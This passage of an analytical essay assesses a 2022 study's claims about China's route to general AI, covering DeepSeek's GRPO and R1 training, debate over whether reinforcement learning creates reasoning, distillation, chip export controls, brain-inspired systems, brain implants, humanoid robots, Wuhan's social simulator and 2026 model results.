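|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A right answer changes the model more when right answers are rare. If all four answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also takes less computing power than the older standard method, which needs a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer is likely to be.

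DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model also began to write longer answers, and used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. V3's training data ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so DeepSeek's filters may have missed some of the solutions. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1 percent on a Chinese mathematics contest held after that date, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

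R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, adding readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, but on a test of factual knowledge it scored 30 percent against o1's 47. The extra training cost $294,000, again at rental prices and excluding the cost of training V3.

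### Did the training create reasoning?

Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to reason, or it may have drawn out an ability that V3 already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead after 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also checked the reasoning on the hardest solvable questions in another benchmark, and found that the base model had reasoned soundly at least once for 24 of 25 questions.

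The last row of the GRPO table helps explain this result, since the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that added a few worked solutions from a teacher model. On average, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8.

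Other researchers think the training does add something. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that the model learned to solve some for the first time but lost the ability to solve even more, which hid the gain in the total. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can combine simple steps it has already mastered into chains of reasoning the base model lacked. By contrast, *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened patterns present from its earliest stages. The question was still open in November 2026, when *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggested that the answer may depend on how much of a task the base model can already do.

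The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly drew out abilities the base model already had and added a few new ones, although Yue's and Cai's teams used much smaller models than V3. DeepSeek's researchers gave a similar explanation, writing that V3 had been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, and so could produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. Much of R1-Zero's ability therefore came from V3 and its training data. That data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek said it had not added on purpose.

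### The second-mover claim

Hannas and colleagues warned in 2022 that China's skill at adopting foreign inventions was a danger in itself. They also credited China with an ability to "operationalize scientific discovery in advance of those making the discoveries". That was wrong for language models, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and its first reasoning models before any Chinese company had an equivalent. But they were right that China follows fast, since DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

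But much of what DeepSeek borrowed was available to everyone. Google researchers had published the transformer architecture that V3 uses and had done early work on mixtures of experts. A laboratory in Paris or Seoul could read the same papers, so DeepSeek's use of them isn't evidence that China has a special system for acquiring technology. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked but hadn't published a method for training them, so DeepSeek had to find its own.

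Chinese companies have also been the first to introduce some methods. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and Cai and colleagues treat it as the representative method for this kind of training. American developers have adopted it too. An American team used GRPO to train DeepCoder-14B, which Yue and colleagues called the most powerful open-source coding model of its type, starting from a model by DeepSeek and Alibaba. This exchange does not fit the 2022 study's description of transfer in one direction.

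Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits the second-mover claim much better. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

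In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that Chinese officials, in talks that July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both sides have an interest in their answer. The American view has some support from Yue and colleagues, who found that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while ordinary reinforcement learning did not. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might also explain K3's weak results in hacking. American models often refuse to write attacks on software, so there would be fewer answers to copy. But K3 may have had less training on security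 tasks. Distillation also can't explain how little computing V3 used per token or the invention of GRPO, so "one factor among several" seems closer to the truth. Distillation is probably a large factor, and it is more useful for following the leader than for overtaking.

### Chips

The only obstacle that Hannas and colleagues named was China's record in basic science, and they were right not to count on it to hold China back. But they did not discuss whether China could get enough advanced chips, although the 2017 plan had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. Their watchboard included advances in chips and computing power as signs of progress, but it did not include shortages. In October 2022, three months after the study came out, the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

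DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with those rules. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the standard version, so DeepSeek's work on overlapping computation and communication was particularly valuable. The United States banned H800 sales to China as well in October 2023.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, show how efficiently Chinese companies used their hardware. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 had in 2023, and scored about 20 points higher. Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3 model used about a hundredth as much as Grok 4, which came out the same month and scored only two points higher. Epoch marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Distillation may explain part of this efficiency,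 since a model that learns from a stronger one benefits from computing that another developer has already done.

A shortage of chips did not stop Chinese companies from following closely, but it probably makes it harder for them to lead. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower knowledge of the world on less training compute, and said it planned to use more. The Council on Foreign Relations said the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to speed up their research, which also takes a lot of computing power. DW, the German broadcaster, said the American restrictions also led Chinese companies to turn to open models built on "good enough" technology.

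### A forecast from 2023

Helen Toner, then at CSET, had served as the "red teamer" for the 2022 study, a reviewer whose job is to look for weaknesses. A year later, in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) addressed American legislators' worry that regulating AI would hand the lead to China. They wrote that China "does not appear poised to surge ahead", arguing that Chinese language models lagged behind and depended heavily on American research and technology, and that Chinese developers already faced much stricter rules.

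That forecast has held up so far, since no Chinese model has taken the overall lead. Their point about dependence is still largely true of chips, but less so of methods. "Illusion" now looks too strong a word for companies that can match an American model within months. The forecast is also compatible with the CSET study's "serious prospect" of Chinese leadership by 2030, which it is too early to judge. One exceptional model could erase a lag of a few months, but the lag has lasted since 2023 and shows no clear sign of closing.

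## What came of the brain-inspired and other alternative paths?

By December 2026 none of the alternative paths had produced anything as versatile as a large language model, though Chinese brain implants now help paralysed patients and most of the world's humanoid robots are in China. The brain-inspired systems and the robots now rely on language models, which they were meant to improve on.

### What Chinese researchers expected

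For *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), Hannas, Chang and colleagues asked nearly 850 Chinese scientists about brain-inspired AI and received 49 complete replies, 24 from specialists and 25 from people in AI or neuroscience more generally. Of those who replied, 74 percent thought brain-inspired AI would someday lead to AGI (83 percent of specialists and 64 percent of generalists). The generalists who expected AGI were evenly split between five to ten years and more than ten, while the specialists leaned toward more than ten.

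That 74 percent represents 36 people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and this one wasn't random. Only about 6 percent of the scientists replied, the reminders went out during the Spring Festival, and the survey coincided with the start of the Covid outbreak. Enthusiasts were presumably more likely to answer. The question was also imprecise, since some researchers call any neural network brain-inspired.

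About 84 percent of respondents expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches. Those five years ended in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, and on any ordinary reading their prediction was wrong. But they answered before GPT-3 existed, and few people elsewhere would have done much better.

The 2022 study's third claim was that research was shifting toward systems that need less data and can apply what they know to new problems. Language models did become much better at new problems, but by training on more data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly fifty times as many.

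Some state money did go to other approaches. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on AGI was for alternative paths. He based this on the number of funding items in official documents, not their value, and said that nobody knew the exact figures. Such a count can mislead because grants vary so much in size. For 2019, Hannas and colleagues found 49 ordinary national grants for brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces, together worth $5.6 million. One of the outlying Wuhan grants was worth almost twice that. The estimate also leaves out company spending, most of which goes to large models.

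### Brain-inspired models and machines

In a September 2025 technical report, the CAS Institute of Automation described SpikingBrain, a direct attempt to bring brain-inspired methods to large models. An ordinary transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The smaller version of SpikingBrain, with 7 billion parameters, keeps a running summary instead, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. Given a text of four million tokens, it began answering more than 100 times sooner than a standard model.

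The institute's researchers also turned the model's internal signals into spikes. About 69 percent of these signals are zero, and on a suitable chip the zeros would use almost no energy. They trained the model on Chinese-made MetaX chips, which is useful while American export controls last.

They made the smaller model by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and training it on about 150 billion more tokens. It scored close to other open models of its size, but below the Qwen model it came from. The speed comes mainly from the running summary, which other language-model developers use too. So SpikingBrain is decent evidence that brain-inspired ideas can make language models cheaper to run, but not that they make the models more capable.

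Zhejiang University's machines are a similar case. The Darwin Mouse of 2020 used 350 to 500 watts. Its successor, the Darwin Monkey, which the university presented in August 2025, uses about 2,000 watts and has 960 chips that emulate more than 2 billion spiking neurons. By the developers' figures, the Monkey has about 17 times as many neurons as the Mouse but roughly the same number of connections, about 100 billion. That is around 50 connections per neuron, while neurons in a real brain often have thousands. The Monkey is impressive engineering and may be useful to neuroscientists, but the university demonstrated reasoning and mathematics on it by running a version of DeepSeek's language model.

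Emulating a whole human brain is still far off. In 2024 an international team published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Hannas and colleagues did better on brain-computer interfaces, at least in their choice of organisations. Their 2022 list included the CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research and Tsinghua University's interface laboratory. In March 2025 surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted a device from the CAS center in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games with it. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research began implanting its device, Beinao-1, the same year. In March 2026 China's medical regulator approved NEO, an implant from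 Tsinghua and the company Neuracle, for people paralysed by spinal cord injuries in the neck. NEO's eight electrodes rest outside the brain's protective membrane and read signals that control a glove, which helps the patient grip.

All of this work is medical, and the evidence for enhancing healthy minds is still mostly statements. Hannas and colleagues quoted Li Yuanqing, who runs an interface centre in Guangzhou, as saying that Chinese research was "still mainly aimed at normal people". They took this as a sign of interest in enhancement, but Li may only have meant that laboratories test their devices on healthy volunteers. Tao Hu, a Shanghai researcher, founded the company NeuroXess in 2021 with the aim of "twinning" human and artificial intelligence, which is a clearer statement of intent.

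The technical obstacles are large. Detecting that a patient wants to close a hand takes far less information than improving someone's memory or reasoning. An enhancement device would probably have to send signals into the brain as well as read them, and scientists don't know which neurons it should target. In 2020, Hannas and colleagues described this lack of causal understanding as the main problem.

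Official support has grown nonetheless. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee named brain-computer interfaces among a handful of technologies to develop faster, in preparation for the 2026 five-year plan. This support will probably lead to more implants, but it isn't evidence that they will produce general AI.

### Robots

The Central Committee's list also included embodied AI, which learns and acts through a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body. It has since received more official attention than the two paths that the 2022 study put beside large models. The study mentioned embodiment only in passing, and its watchboard would have had trouble following the subject because the glossary translated "embodiment" as *tixian*, an everyday word for "reflect" or "express", rather than *jushen*, the term Chinese AI researchers use.

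By December 2025, Hannas and colleagues were calling embodied AI perhaps the next big phase of Chinese AI. Beijing's embodied AI plan for 2025 to 2027 called for more than 100 key technologies, about 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). A national guide to grading embodied systems made AGI its fifth and highest stage. The AGI passage in the 2026 five-year plan, as quoted by ChinaTalk, names embodied AI, AI agents and "swarm intelligence" but not brain-inspired AI.

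The robots have improved quickly. The winner of Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in 2025, relied on human control and took more than two and a half hours. Zhao (2026), in *Embodied AI*, reports that a year later a robot ran the course autonomously in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. China accounted for 80 percent of the world's humanoid installations, according to the Little Red Podcast.

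Running a marked course is a narrow skill, but it's less clear what the robots can do at work. The Wire China's *The Robots Are Coming!* reported that China expected to make 100,000 humanoids in a year, but asked whether the technology was good enough for customers to buy them all. It said the robots had so far done best as influencers. CSIS's *Embodied AI and the Transformation of China’s Robotics Industry*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, also warned that they might be less impressive than they first appear. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from a German institute that studies China, pointed out that the industry still depends on Nvidia's chips and software.

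The case for robots as a path to AGI is that a system that acts in the world gets constant corrective feedback and a nearly unlimited supply of new data, and that networked robots can share what each one learns. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI. Hannas and colleagues conceded that embodiment "per se will not lead automatically to AGI", and that much of the research might only make better robots.

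They also quoted Pu Muming, one of China's most prominent neuroscientists and head of the CAS brain-science centre in Shanghai. Pu expected humanoid robots to be the most active field of the next five to ten years, and said that a language model "can serve as the brain of the robot". China's industry ministry also wants humanoids with brains based on large models. On this view, embodied AI is more a use for language models than a substitute for them.

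### Wuhan and the predicted clone

The 2022 study predicted clones of BIGAI, first in Shanghai and then in the provinces. Four months later, Peking University opened an AI institute in Wuhan. Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, and its executive director is Wu Zhiqiang, a former professor at Wright State University in Ohio. The head of a BIGAI laboratory has spoken publicly about the Wuhan institute's main project.

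This looks like a clone in most of the ways that matter, although it belongs to Peking University rather than BIGAI. In 2025 Fudan University in Shanghai set up an Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI, which Hannas and colleagues treated as completing the regional pattern. They showed that the institute shares Zhu's interest in values and embodiment, but not that BIGAI was involved. BIGAI's approach therefore spread as predicted, except that it reached a province first.

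The Wuhan institute's project is a "large-scale social simulator". Developers build a virtual city, fill it with simulated people who have needs and values, and watch how they respond to events or policies. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and proposed uses such as monitoring population flows. In March 2025 Chen Shuo of BIGAI described a virtual society of millions of people that could simulate the long-term effects of government decisions. Hannas and colleagues argued that the simulator would learn from the people it helps to govern and so progress toward AGI. They thought the project could be far more important than DeepSeek's early work.

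The evidence for this is thin. Hannas and colleagues took their account of the simulator's abilities from its developers, officials and the Chinese press, with no outside test. They presented a guide from the national science foundation as confirmation of state backing, but the passage they quoted is a general call for research on multi-agent simulation and doesn't mention Wuhan. They also cited AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua, as further development of the same idea, but its simulated people run on large language models.

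A fair test would have the simulator forecast something measurable, such as traffic after a road closure, and compare its forecast with those from simpler methods. To support the claim about AGI, the developers would also need to show that a system trained in the simulator handles unfamiliar tasks better than one trained without it. Otherwise the simulated people may only reflect their designers' assumptions.

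BIGAI has stayed close to its original plan. CSET noted in a 2023 profile that the institute had chosen not to pursue very large language models. In January 2024, BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl whose abilities its researchers compared with those of a three- or four-year-old. Zhu has likened progress on language models to climbing Everest when the real goal is the moon. But BIGAI researchers built LEO, an agent meant to act in three-dimensional spaces, around an open language model.

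Wuhan has become a substantial centre for computing and applied AI, with about a thousand AI companies by local counts. Its AI Computing Center grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). That is modest by the standards of model developers, since High-Flyer's 10,000 A100 chips could reach about 3,100 petaflops at the precision such centres usually quote, nearly eight times as much. None of China's seven leading developers of large models is based in Wuhan. The study's fifth claim, that the city was emerging as a centre for advanced AI, holds for infrastructure and one unusual research programme, but not for the most capable systems.

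### The case against language models

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that the alternatives mattered because language models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning or for separating facts from inventions. Writing out intermediate steps, as OpenAI's o1 does, helps, they said, but leaves the models without a core "reasoning engine". They also argued that China might gain an advantage by also funding other approaches, while American companies had bet nearly everything on language models. They compared this with solar panels, where early state support had helped China to dominate the market.

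The comparison with solar panels is weak because they already worked when China invested in them, and large-scale production made them cheaper. Nobody has a working alternative path to AGI to scale up in the same way.

The paper's evidence on Chinese opinion is better, since it quotes many senior scientists who doubt that language models will be enough. But several of them are building language models themselves. Tang Jie, who thinks human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", founded Zhipu. Hannas and colleagues also reviewed 63 papers and picked out 24 as examples of Chinese research on the models' shortcomings. Some of these propose alternatives, such as networks of spiking neurons. Others are about better prompts, more efficient fine-tuning or fewer false statements, which are routine improvements to language models. Tang and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, helped write one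 of these.

That May, Hannas and colleagues repeated their complaint about poor monitoring. They also concluded from DeepSeek's success that the gap with America was narrower than people had imagined and that bigger models might not be the only way forward. The first conclusion was fair, but DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to build a language model, which if anything strengthened the case for language models. In December they made embodied AI their main example of another path.

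### The results of 2026

Language models then did a great deal of reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). A day after the proof was complete, it had also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. If language models lack a reasoning engine, that did not prevent these proofs, and Hannas and colleagues never said how to tell whether a model has one.

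Mathematics suits these models because a computer can check the answers. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the 2022 study's idea of general AI, since a system must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored below 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard set-up and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

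Some weaknesses remain. In November Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

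Hannas and colleagues could reasonably argue from this that success on tests, even very hard ones, doesn't show that language models are sufficient for general AI, because most tests have clear goals and checkable answers, and much human work has neither. They could add that today's best systems are no longer just text predictors. Developers connect them to outside tools and train them by reinforcement learning, which Hannas and colleagues traced to research on how brains learn from rewards. Hannas told The Washington Times in 2025 that developers would have to add modules to the models, and "sooner or later" give them bodies.

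This reply supports the claim that bigger models alone won't be enough, which may well be true, but it supports the claim about China much less. Language-model developers added the reinforcement learning and tools, and American companies usually did so first. China's work on spiking neurons, brain implants and social simulators hasn't yet given it a lead in general capability. The reply also makes the original argument hard to test, since its defenders can count any improvement to a language model as one of the missing parts.

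The authors have given up their distinction between general AI and AGI. They told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that both countries have the same goal. But they have apparently not changed their minds about language models. Hannas discussed the embodied AI paper on the ChinaPower podcast in February 2026, before the mathematical proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the published summary contains no sign that he had reconsidered.
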